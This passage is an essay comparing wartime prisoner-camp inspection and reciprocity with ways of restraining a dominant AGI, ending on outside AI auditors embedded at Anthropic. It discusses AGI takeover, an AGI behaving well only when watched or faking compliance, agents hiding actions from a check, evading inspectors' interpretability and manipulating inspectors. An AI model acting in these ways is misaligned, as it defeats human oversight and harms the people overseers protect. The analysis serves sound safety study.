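Retaliation falls on prisoners who have done nothing. After the Dieppe raid of 1942, the Germans discovered British orders to tie prisoners' hands, and they shackled more than 1,000 Canadians. Britain and Canada chained German prisoners in reply. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, both sides took a year to back down. In October 1942 Hitler also ordered his forces to shoot captured commandos, and the risk to German prisoners in Allied camps did not deter him.

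The political scientist James Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), tried to measure how well reciprocity works across many wars. His book draft *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) describes the data, which cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow and his assistants scored how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians and poison gas. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. The team used mostly historians' accounts to judge how serious and frequent the violations were, and sorted the cases into four levels from full compliance to noncompliance.

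Enemies tended to behave alike. Both sides were at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases (54%, counting each pair of enemies twice, once from each side), compared with the 33% we would expect if the same scores were matched at random. In about 93% of cases they were no more than one level apart, but this is weaker evidence. Most armies scored in the top two levels, so random matching would put about 78% of pairs within one level.

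Some of this agreement has nothing to do with retaliation. For example, both sides usually refrain from using gas, and both often harm civilians. Morrow adjusts for such differences between issues and still finds that each side behaves worse when the other does. If both have ratified the relevant treaty and one goes from full compliance to none, the other's compliance falls by about one level on a four-level scale. Once one side has committed its first violation, the other has almost a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days, though Morrow warns that the timing doesn't prove a motive.

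States rarely showed restraint when their enemy showed none. Morrow found only seven cases in which one side chose to keep treating the enemy's wounded humanely while the other frequently committed major violations. In the other lopsided cases, the better-behaved side could do little to strike back. Many of the states that broke the rules unexpectedly early also had little to fear. Italy bombed civilians in Ethiopia, which had too few aircraft to retaliate, and Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

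In Morrow's data, the difference in power between the two sides had surprisingly little effect on conduct overall. But even the strongest state had soldiers whom an enemy could shoot or capture, so this finding may not be encouraging for people facing an AGI.

An AGI might have no prisoners to worry about. While the outcome was still contested, people might hold a copy of it, but it could have thousands of others and might not care what happened to that one. A captured soldier, by contrast, has a family who will write to the government. People could threaten something the AGI did value, such as its computers, but the record offers little help in judging such a threat. Morrow found that states whose prisoners were mistreated tended to mistreat prisoners in return, but he found no regular pattern of states answering one kind of abuse with another. People could not retaliate against an AGI by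 mistreating prisoners if they held nobody it cared about.

### Why Germany fed some prisoners and starved others

Germany's treatment of captured soldiers in the Second World War is the most striking case of a captor behaving differently towards different enemies. In its *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum gives the figures:

| Prisoners in German hands | Number captured | Deaths | Death rate |
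|---|---|---|---|
| British and American | 231,000 | about 8,300 | 3.6% |
| Soviet | about 5.7 million | about 3.3 million | about 57% |

If Soviet prisoners had died at the Western rate, about 205,000 of them would have died.

Reciprocity is one explanation. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the 1929 Convention, and each expected the others to observe it. The Soviet Union had not ratified it. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, the legal scholar Adam Chilton calls this contrast the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument. In 1941 Germany also held millions of Soviet soldiers while the Soviet Union held few Germans, and German leaders expected to win within months.

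The treaty cannot explain all of it. In September 1941 Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, protested that general international law still protected Soviet prisoners even though the Convention did not. The Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, cites his protest and rejects the treaty defence as "quite without foundation". Moscow had also shown some willingness to cooperate. The memoir *Instead of arms* says that Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the ICRC in June 1941 that his government was inclined to exchange information about prisoners if the other side did the same. But *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* records that Moscow saw no need to consider an Italian proposal to apply the 1929 rules reciprocally, because it claimed that an older treaty covered the main questions.

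German officers also had the practical excuse that they had captured more men than they were ready to feed. The Holocaust Museum rejects this explanation and describes the deaths as deliberate policy. The Nazis regarded Slavs as subhuman and Soviet soldiers as carriers of a Jewish-Bolshevik conspiracy, but saw the British and Americans as racial equals.

In the Second World War, Germany murdered Jewish soldiers captured from the Red Army but generally left those from the British and American armies alive in ordinary prisoner-of-war camps, with some terrible exceptions. Racial ideology alone doesn't explain the difference, because it would have doomed Jewish soldiers from every army. Germany probably spared some prisoners it would otherwise have killed because it feared British and American retaliation.

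This is bad for captives whose captor dislikes them and has nothing to fear from their side. An AGI would be in the captor's position if it wanted the land and electricity that people use, even if it didn't hate anyone.

### Neutral states and the public

While the United States was still neutral, Germany restrained itself to keep American goodwill, because the United States might join its enemies. A neutral without such influence can do little more than ask. In November 1941 the US State Department urged Sweden, which represented Soviet interests in Germany, to persuade Moscow to apply the Geneva rules on a reciprocal basis. As a fallback, it proposed that the Soviet government declare it would do so without formally joining the Convention. Neither the United States nor Sweden could make Germany and the Soviet Union spare each other's prisoners.

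An AGI might care about the goodwill of countries it didn't yet control if they could join a coalition against it. Once it could defeat any such coalition, it would have no more reason to care about their goodwill than Hitler had to care about Sweden's in 1941.

Public opinion restrains leaders best where the public can remove them. Morrow found that democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified, whereas ratification made little difference to how other governments behaved. One explanation is that democratic leaders who break a public promise have to answer to voters. But Morrow's data can't separate voters' influence from a democracy's habit of obeying the law. Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record, partly because no treaty covered aerial bombing and democracies did most of it.

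Captors sometimes want their treatment of prisoners publicized. Japan's Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 allowed the execution of captured bomber crews. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who carried out such executions, later testified that the law was meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. An AGI facing resistance might likewise publicize its treatment of rebels, and an accurate report would then spread the threat.

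The ICRC rarely makes public denunciations, and their effect depends heavily on who is listening. In 1983 and 1984 it appealed to all the states party to the Geneva Conventions to make Iran and Iraq respect them, accusing the two countries of abuses that included killing captured soldiers. The United Nations sent a mission to both countries' prisoner-of-war camps in early 1985. But the war continued until 1988, and Iran shut ICRC delegates out of its camps for long periods.

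The ICRC condemned the detention camps in Bosnia in August 1992, a week after television pictures of starving prisoners were broadcast worldwide. Its delegates then gained access to more of the camps, and that October the warring parties agreed to release their detainees. Thousands had left the camps by the end of the year. But the pictures had already caused an outcry, and Western governments were considering intervention, so it is hard to know how much the ICRC's statement added to the pressure.

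In June 2007 the ICRC accused Myanmar's military government of forcing detainees to carry supplies for the army and of abusing villagers near the Thai border. The ICRC had already stopped visiting the country's prisons because officials wouldn't allow private interviews. The generals were able to ignore the criticism for more than five years, and the visits resumed only in 2013, after a new government had begun to seek better relations with the West.

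These are only three of several cases, and we can't know how they would have turned out without the statement. They suggest that a denunciation helps most when powerful outsiders are already prepared to act. An AGI with no such outsiders to fear could treat a denunciation, the ICRC's strongest measure, as just another opinion, unless it valued approval for its own sake.

### Punishment after defeat

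A captor who expects to lose may treat prisoners well to save his own neck. The calculation depends on how likely he thinks defeat is. Take the captor from the earlier example, who would gain 10 from mistreatment and has an aversion of 2. Suppose the victors would impose a punishment worth 50 to him, and that they would certainly find out. Then he holds back if

2 + 50 × (chance of defeat) ≥ 10

or when he puts that chance at 16% or more. A captor who is sure of victory needn't worry about the punishment at all, however severe it is.

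Even certain defeat may not deter people from killing their captives. At noon on 15 August 1945, officers in Fukuoka listened to Emperor Hirohito announce Japan's surrender. Colonel Sato and others then took 17 captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. Morrow, who opens his book with this episode, notes that a military court sentenced Sato and eight others to death in 1948, and that General MacArthur commuted their sentences two years later. The officers had clear notice that Americans would soon be in charge, but anger or loyalty apparently mattered more to them.

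Punishment can also fall on the wrong person. After the American Civil War, a military commission blamed Captain Henry Wirz for the deaths of 14,000 prisoners at Andersonville, and he was the only Confederate official the Union executed. The encyclopedia entry *Prisoners of War* concludes that he was probably guilty of inefficiency rather than the conspiracy for which he was convicted. A commandant who expects to be tried as a scapegoat however he treats his prisoners has less reason to treat them well.

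An inspector can strengthen this deterrent by keeping records that a later court could use, though the ICRC stays out of court to keep its access. Such records would deter an AGI only if they could outlast its rule and somebody could end that rule. People might punish an AGI that tried to take over and failed, but by the third stage it would put its chance of defeat close to zero.

The pressures that worked on human captors therefore fail against an AGI that has already won, because each depends on someone who still has the power to hurt the captor. Several people have suggested audiences that might keep some of that power for longer.

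### People the AGI still needs

At first an AGI would need people to run power stations, repair data centres, mine metals and make chips. If it earned money through contracts, it would also need courts to enforce them and banks to hold the money. People could then punish mistreatment by refusing to work, freezing its accounts or declaring its contracts void.

An inspector could be very useful here, because a strike needs many people to act together. A worker who suspects that the AGI is mistreating people may keep quiet if she thinks nobody else will walk out. She would learn from a public report both what is happening and that her colleagues know it too. Morrow thinks treaties work partly in this way, by creating shared expectations about what each side will do. A confidential report to the AGI would not help the workers organise.

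Dependence on labour protects only the people whose labour the captor needs. By the Holocaust Museum's count, Germany released about a million Soviet prisoners to serve as auxiliaries for its army and the SS, while 3.3 million others died. If an AGI needed one person in a hundred, a threat to strike might protect that person and perhaps her family. The AGI could also pay these workers well enough that they would not risk their positions for everyone else.

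This lever works only if people are hard to replace, able to organise, and willing to make sacrifices for strangers. It stops working once the AGI has robots that can build and repair other robots, and computers that no human can switch off. This could happen gradually. A strike by chip engineers would be devastating while only they could run the factories, but only a nuisance once the AGI had a year's supply of chips and a working substitute for the engineers. The legal part stops working once the AGI can protect its property and collect its debts without a court.

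People might try to delay the point at which the AGI could manage without them by reserving essential jobs for humans. They would give up some of the savings from automation, and any country or company that refused to do the same would have an advantage. An inspector could at least warn them how close that point was.

### Rival AGIs

If several AGIs existed, each might care how the others reacted. A rival could attack an AGI that mistreated people, refuse to cooperate with it, or offer its captives somewhere to go. The rival would also be capable enough to check an inspector's findings or investigate for itself.

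A rival might act because it cared about people. Carlsmith's hopes for the contested stage depend partly on such AIs. But even a rival that didn't care about people could learn from how an AGI treated its captives. If the AGI had promised to protect people and broke the promise as soon as it could, other AGIs might expect the same treatment when they became weaker.

Germany starved millions of Soviet prisoners in the Second World War, but Britain and the United States still kept to the reciprocal arrangement with Germany that protected their own captured men. Giving it up would have endangered those men without helping the Soviet prisoners. An AGI could similarly get a reputation for keeping its agreements with the strong and betraying the weak, and its powerful rivals might find this acceptable.

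A rival may defend the victims when it can use them. Morrow notes that in the First World War, Russia tried to protect Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and recruited troops from among them. The Turkish authorities committed mass atrocities against the Armenians anyway. If people were useful to one AGI as workers, informants or soldiers, another AGI might treat them worse because it saw them as the enemy's recruits.

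A balance between AGIs would help people only if the rivals stayed strong enough to hurt each other, had some reason to object to human suffering, and disagreed too much to strike a bargain at people's expense. An inspector couldn't do much to prevent one AGI from winning or the rivals from making such a bargain, though he might warn the weaker AGIs that another was pulling ahead.

### Trading partners with rights

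We might arrange matters so that an AGI gains by making deals with people, instead of hoping that it will need them. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They model people and an AGI whose goals differ from theirs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Because people own the AGI under present law, it has little to lose by attacking, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war.

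Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs certain legal rights would change this. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies already can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little because it would not give people and AIs a profitable way to deal with each other. With contracts and property, the two sides could make many small trades over a long time, so each would stand to lose future business by attacking.

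Suppose, using invented numbers, that trade is worth 5 a year to the AGI and that it values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 5/0.05 = 100. A successful takeover would be worth 300, and an attempt reduces the AGI's payoff by 10 whether or not it succeeds. If the AGI has a 30% chance of success, an attack is worth 0.3 × 300 − 10 = 80, so it does better to keep trading.

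If an attack's chance of success rises to 90%, the attack is worth 260, and trade would have to be worth 13 a year instead of 5 to match it. But an AGI this powerful will probably be able to make most of what it used to buy, so the value of trade may be falling when it would need to rise.

Economists' standard reply to the worry that people would have nothing to sell is the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that even an AGI better than people at everything could profit from trading with them. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery.

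The principle doesn't determine how much people would earn. If the AGI could copy itself cheaply, its hours would not be scarce like the surgeon's, and a human wage might fall below the cost of food. The principle also doesn't imply that trade is more profitable than robbery. The surgeon gains more from hiring the secretary than from doing her own typing, but she might gain still more by taking his house if nobody could stop her.

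Trade would help inspectors restrain an AGI. If it dealt with millions of people and companies, each would want to know whether it had cheated the others, and an honest inspector could tell them. Medieval merchants depended on this kind of reputation where courts were weak. Reputation would restrain the AGI as long as its partners could take their business elsewhere and it wanted that business more than it wanted their property. It would protect captives only if the partners cared how the AGI treated them, and many firms have bought from suppliers who treated their workers terribly.

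The commitment problem applies here too, because people would have to respect an AGI's property even when they could seize it. They would also be helping it accumulate money and legal standing during the contested stage. Trade might make an attack by the AGI both less attractive and easier, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### Observers outside the AGI's world

The remaining candidate is whoever might be running our world as a computer simulation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that an AI might behave well because it could be living in one. An advanced civilisation might create many simulated worlds, perhaps to find out how newly powerful AIs treat the people around them. An AGI inside one could have the same experiences as an AGI in the real world. If it thought there was a fair chance someone was watching, it might avoid doing anything the watchers would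 punish.

Unlike ICRC delegates, these observers would need no permission to enter, could see into every room at once, and could switch the captor off. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their tracks from a check that didn't exist, but an AGI could not hide anything from whoever was running its world.

Even a small chance of being watched might be enough to restrain the AGI if it had to give up very little to leave people in peace. Suppose it had to give up one millionth of everything it could own, and the simulators would reward it with something it valued as much as the whole. It should then leave people in peace if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is at least about one in a million. If it had to give up half of everything it could own, that chance would have to be at least one in three.

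The idea that an AGI would behave well in case it is in a simulation assumes that it knows what the simulators want. They might reward kindness to weaker beings, or they might be studying how quickly an AI can take over a planet and ending the runs in which it hesitates. Without evidence either way, the possible rewards and punishments could cancel out. An AGI might also care only about the real world. If it wanted as many real factories as possible, a reward inside a simulation would not matter to it, and it would act as though it were not in a simulation, because only then could its actions lead to real factories.

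Bostrom expects the effect to be strongest while an AI is still young. Simulating an AI confined to a small part of one planet would take far less computation than simulating one that had spread across galaxies, so a civilisation could run many more simulations of confined AIs. As the AGI expanded and its world remained convincing, it would have more reason to think that the world was real. Fear of simulators might therefore restrain it during the contested stage and the first years of its rule, then fade.

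Developers could try to persuade an AGI that it might be in a test by running many realistic tests of their own, so that a real opportunity to seize power looked like another test. This would fail if the AGI could recognise the tests. A simulator outside our world would not have this problem, but people can't arrange for one to exist or find out what it would approve of.

If an AGI feared simulators who could see everything, human inspectors would play no part in restraining it. The simulators would not need the inspectors' reports, so the AGI would behave just as well in a country that had never admitted an inspector.

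## Whether an AGI with humanlike social drives would care what observers think

Retaliation, lost trade and punishment restrain a captor only while somebody can still hurt it. But people also behave well for the sake of others who can't hurt them. A diner may leave a good tip in a restaurant she will never visit again, and a son may keep a promise to a father who has died. If an AGI cared about approval in this way, an observer with no power might still restrain it, because it would want the observer to think well of it. Its own aversion to mistreating people, the v in the restraint condition, would then restrain it as fear restrains most human captors.

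Steven Byrnes has a detailed theory of why people care what others think and of what might happen if programmers gave an AGI the same motive. Nobody has tested the theory on the kind of AGI he has in mind, because none exists.

### Where a brain-like AGI would get its motives

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns and forms motives by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner gets a reward signal and comes to want whatever brought the reward. In people, the rules for giving reward are innate. There are dozens of them, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write these rules and could choose any they liked.

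*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a scenario in which someone has copied the brain's way of learning and built a powerful AGI that lies and cheats to get its reward. Its programmers ask Byrnes what reward rules would make it behave decently, while other groups are at most a year or two from building their own. He thinks this would probably end in human extinction, but he looks for the least hopeless answer, beginning with the drives that sometimes make humans kind.

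Byrnes doesn't expect large language models, which learn largely by imitating human writing, to become AGI, though the companies that built the most capable AI systems of 2026 on them evidently have higher hopes. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he accepts that language models already act somewhat as if they cared about approval, since they imitate people who do. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists think the behaviour is shallow and will break down as the models become more powerful; Byrnes takes no side. If AGI comes from reinforcement learning instead, he expects it to have no drive for approval unless programmers deliberately build one in, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

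### From Zoe's smile to an inner audience

Byrnes traces much of human social behaviour to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The circuit is his hypothesis, and neuroscientists have not identified the cells that would make it up. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts its rewards into four kinds:

| How we see the other person | They are not thinking about us | They are thinking about us |
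|---|---|---|
| As a friend, or someone we admire | Sympathy Reward: we feel good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: we feel good when they are pleased with us and bad when they are not |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: we enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: we enjoy picking fights with them |

He would leave the two enemy rewards out of an AGI.

Suppose you tell Zoe, whom you admire, about something you did, and she smiles. Her pleasure sets off Approval Reward in your brain, so you want to do more of what pleased her. A thought alone can also set off the reward, as when you realise an hour later that a puzzling remark of hers was a compliment.

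Byrnes uses the example of a large spider to explain how a thought can do this. If the brain gave a bad signal only at the sight of a spider, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. To keep them wary, the reward system itself has to react to the belief that a spider is nearby. In the same way, it reacts to the belief that Zoe approves, even when she is somewhere else, and more weakly to approval you only imagine.

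People imagine how they look to others without effort, and Byrnes thinks most people get small rewards from this thousands of times a day. He identifies this feeling with pride. Someone who admires honest people feels slightly better for telling the truth, even if nobody could ever check, because she imagines their approval. Imagined approval also affects which desires she wants to have. She may crave sweets and wish she didn't, because the people she looks up to would not be impressed by the craving. Her reward system can respond to her private thoughts even though those people can't observe them.

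One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that Adam Smith had a similar idea. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith argued that we judge ourselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see us, and that we want to deserve praise as well as receive it.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports part of the theory. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this helped norms to spread. But it counts any regular behaviour as a norm, including behaviour that people might drop when nobody is looking. Byrnes needs the stronger claim that people keep to norms when they are alone.

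### A robot that wants to be seen

Byrnes expects that if developers tried to get the same result by rewarding an AI whenever they saw it follow the rules, they would only teach it to want people to notice it following them.

In an invented example, a robot does 100 tasks, and its owner secretly watches 30 of them. She gives it 5 points each time she sees it obey the rules, and it loses 1 point for the effort of obeying on each task. A robot that always obeys gets 150 − 100 = 50 points. A robot that has learned to tell when she is watching, and obeys only then, gets 150 − 30 = 120. If it can fake obedience on those 30 tasks for half the effort, it gets 135. The more capable the robot is, the more likely it is to find the second and third strategies.

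Approval Reward is harder to cheat because it can be triggered by planning an act as well as by doing it. If you plan to break a promise to Zoe after she leaves the room, you know about the plan, and imagining what she would think of you feels bad even before you break the promise.

In July, OpenAI's agents behaved rather like the robot when they tried to hide their actions from a check they believed was in place. But one incident is weak evidence, and those agents were not brain-like AGIs.

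Byrnes mentions that a bad intention can also harm the person who has it, even if they never act on it, because somebody else may detect it. Most people hide their intentions imperfectly, so this risk probably contributes to human honesty too. Inspectors who could read an AGI's internal computations might likewise detect its bad intentions. Byrnes leaves this possibility aside because it has its own problems. For instance, an AGI that knew about such inspectors would have a reason to think in ways they couldn't read.

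### Why institutions mostly work

Byrnes thinks courts, tax offices and police forces work because nearly everyone has Approval Reward. He estimates that roughly 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who break them. The honest officers in a police force can then find and remove the few corrupt ones.

He asks readers to imagine life without this. You buy a burglar alarm, but the company might be planning to rob you, and so might the installer. You could check their reputations, but the people vouching for them might be in on it. Checks and balances don't get rid of the problem, because somebody has to operate them. He also points out that giving a corrupt country a good constitution doesn't make it as well governed as Switzerland.

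Camp inspection depends on the same kind of trust. An interpreter has to translate honestly, a delegate has to refuse a bribe, and an official up the chain of command has to read the report and feel that something is wrong. Reciprocity and reputation also explain some of this conduct, and Byrnes's 99% is a guess, so we can't tell how much of the conduct comes from pride.

A reader objected that Approval Reward might keep norm enforcement going but couldn't have started it, because punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied with a two-step story. In the first step, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and Alice gets angry because Beth is spoiling her evening. Everyone learns from many such quarrels that people get angry about things they think are bad. In the second step, Carol can impress Doris, who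 values honesty, by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how the first step happens in the brain.

Byrnes expects that, by default, no AGI will care about norms for their own sake. If he is right, people who used AIs to inspect an AGI could not rely on the ordinary decency they expect from a Red Cross interpreter. They would need rules that held even when the enforcers themselves wanted to break them, and he doubts anyone can invent such rules.

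### The guards had these drives too

Nearly all prison guards have presumably had both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, yet camps have still needed inspectors. These drives might therefore not be enough to make an AGI a decent captor.

Approval Reward makes people want the respect of particular people, whom Byrnes calls their "friends and idols". A young guard whose comrades despise the prisoners may win respect by being cruel and lose it by sharing his bread with them. If he imagines the same comrades watching when he is alone on night duty, he may be cruel then too. The drive makes people take pride in whatever their group admires, even when it is terrible.

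Sympathy is unreliable for other reasons. *Social drives 1* describes five ways in which it can fail to start or become very weak. Byrnes does not discuss camps, so the examples from them here are illustrations of his theory and not findings about real guards:

- We don't pay attention to the person. A guard on the perimeter may never look inside the huts.
- We don't see the person as a person. A guard may look at a shaved head and a number and never at a face.
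- We see the person as an enemy, so that suffering seems deserved or even pleasant.
- The person seems unimportant to us, which weakens sympathy without ending it.
- We believe the person is fine. A visitor who sees only the café at Theresienstadt may feel no distress for anyone.

Sympathy is also painful, so people have a motive to bring about one of these conditions. The easiest way to stop feeling bad about a starving man is to look away from him. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking than that people look away, and he thinks Approval Reward partly explains it, since other people admire compassion. A guard whose comrades laugh at compassion also loses this reason to keep looking.

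An inspector can work against several of these failures without threatening anyone. He makes the commandant talk about prisoners by name, and he may bring a doctor who can show that they are underweight. He also offers an outsider's opinion, which matters if the commandant respects doctors, Switzerland, or the sort of person who works for the Red Cross.

This effect is hard to isolate in the historical record, because a visitor who might shame a commandant could also report him. Germany treated British prisoners better than Soviet ones, which partly fits the theory. But most Jewish prisoners from the Western armies survived, which suggests that fear of retaliation, rather than sympathy, restrained Germany.

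The same drives can make observers unpopular. Byrnes discusses what the blogger Jai called "The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", the habit of blaming anyone who has contact with a problem and doesn't solve it, while ignoring everyone who stayed away. Byrnes thinks we learn from childhood that a person who can talk calmly to someone in pain and then leave is probably not a friend. A delegate who inspects a camp, writes a confidential report and goes home fits this description, even if he has done more for the prisoners than his critics have. An AGI that wanted to avoid blame might prefer to avoid people in trouble. It could also learn that people often give as much credit for a convincing show of grief as for help.

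### Whose approval would count

Even if programmers gave an AGI Approval Reward, it might not care what people thought. One of Byrnes's readers compared this to how people treat birds. Birds have preferences that we can observe, but people don't worry about whether a bird approves of their lunch. An AGI might see humans the same way.

Byrnes answered that settling the question would require a much more specific AGI design than anyone has, because programmers could adjust things that evolution could not. He thinks people have innate detectors that respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and gentle touch. These reliably lead us to care about our families and not about bacteria, but people differ on cases in between, such as flies. Programmers could attach an AGI's social drives to ordinary software that recognises human faces and speech. The AGI might still change its mind later, as people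 do about bees after reading an article or making new friends.

An AGI might also find its friends and idols among other AGIs. Byrnes thinks we care most about the approval of people who strike us as important, which is why teenagers copy slightly older teenagers rather than middle-aged adults. An AGI might find other AGIs far more impressive than any human. If they thought well of people, their influence could protect us, but if they regarded us as a waste of resources, an AGI that wanted their respect would have a new reason to treat us badly.

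Copies of the AGI would be even worse at restraining it. Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers, partly because admiration is pleasant and they can choose their company. An AGI could create its own admirers by copying itself. A thousand copies that shared its opinions would approve of nearly everything it did, and it could sincerely believe that everyone it respected was on its side.

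If the AGI did want the approval of living humans, however, Byrnes thinks that desire alone could be disastrous, because the surest way to get people's admiration is to control their minds. The AGI might brainwash everyone into adoring it and then alter human brains so that they could adore it more. An inspector would be among the first people it manipulated, because his approval would be valuable to it.

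An AGI that needs a real inspector's approval has a motive to deceive or manipulate him. An imaginary audience avoids this danger because the AGI can't manipulate it into lowering its standards. Some people already hold themselves to the standards of such an audience, trying to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. But if the AGI's conduct depended only on an imaginary audience, it would behave the same whether or not an inspector came, so inspection wouldn't restrain it.

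People who spend years without honest company often lose their sense of how others see them, so an AGI that judges itself by an imagined audience may occasionally need correction from a real one. An observer could provide this if the AGI mainly wanted to be an AGI that good people would respect, and listened when he told it that it was falling short. The observer would also have to be hard for the AGI to replace with a flatterer, and the AGI would have to want to keep him.

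### When nobody could ever catch it

Byrnes was long unsure whether pride would survive a complete loss of fear, and in the *Notes* he works through the question in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures somebody catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that this keeps him honest because someone might really catch him, whereas a superhuman AGI could think of lies it knew nobody would ever detect, and so would never picture being caught. The pessimist also notes that people with unchecked power over others tend to behave badly.

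The optimist replies that Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. Yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident he is right. He seems to care more about being honest and correct than about how others react. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held power in Singapore for three decades and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee is only one example, and he never had anything like the power of an AGI that ruled the world.

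Feelings can outlast the beliefs that justified them, at least for a while. Byrnes compares a person tempted to break a norm in secret to someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. The person on the box is nervous even though she knows the spider can't get out, but if she sat there every day for a year, she would probably relax. Similarly, an AGI might feel uneasy the first time it did something shameful in perfect safety and much less uneasy the thousandth time.

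Byrnes concludes that a kind of pride survives extreme differences in power, but that it arises only under certain conditions and an AGI would not get it automatically.

### What Byrnes would build

An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would be dangerous. It would want people to feel pleasure, whatever else they wanted, and Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting people's wishes. But over many years, an AGI with both drives might gradually shift human norms until people accepted such treatment. The optimist in the *Notes* expects a proud AGI to notice this and object. He adds that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between ought to work, although nobody knows what it is.

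Programmers would also have to find the AGI's own concepts for human feelings among everything it had learned, and connect them to its reward. Byrnes has no complete model of human emotions to guide this work.

Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine. The person's friends may admire wine experts, or the person may love wine and then come to admire others who love it. For an AGI, Byrnes prefers the second route. If it learned from one person's approval, it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest wins approval. He would rather build an AGI that hated feeling confused and enjoyed working things out, hoping it would come to take pride in telling people the truth.

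Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and wants it to advise people on how to survive the arrival of more dangerous AIs. It would also be unusually easy to inspect, since it would volunteer its own faults. Byrnes currently likes this plan best, but he says he hates it and expects it to fail. People might ignore the AGI's advice, or it might care so much about the future that it would escape and take charge itself.

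In his replies to readers, Byrnes says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, though he can't prove it won't. One reader suggests that an AGI could rewrite its own reward or fool the people whose approval it wanted, and Byrnes says his own worries overlap with these.

Another reader doubted Byrnes's theory of human motives. Byrnes claims that someone saving up for a car is mostly enjoying the pride of saving. The reader objected that if Approval Reward can explain even this, it could explain almost anything, and that it is unclear how its predictions differ from those of a rival theory. Byrnes plans to compare his ideas with research on how human personalities differ, which might help to answer this objection. Even if that research supports his account of humans, the drives might work differently in a machine with no body, childhood or equals.

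Testing copies of the AGI might not reveal whether it took pride in honesty or only wanted to seem honest, because both kinds of AGI would behave identically whenever they suspected a test.

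## How third-party AI auditing compares with camp inspection

Nobody has a superhuman AGI to inspect, but outside assessors have started working inside the companies that are trying to build one. They are inspecting the company, so most of the sceptic's objections do not apply. They still face the same problems as Red Cross delegates, such as who lets them in, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

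On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. His first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with almost as much access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until recently, companies called in outsiders only after training, shortly before a public release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. An assessor who arrives that late can't watch for trouble during training.

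### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share other information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

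Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

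METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also planning a middle tier of evaluators, who will see more than SecureBio does and will be able to publish without approval.

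Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the state, and the bank can't remove him. Large banks also get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, though he would rather have them there than not. His worry seems reasonable, since the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not read even 1,300 transcripts without AI help.

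### Four assessors at OpenAI

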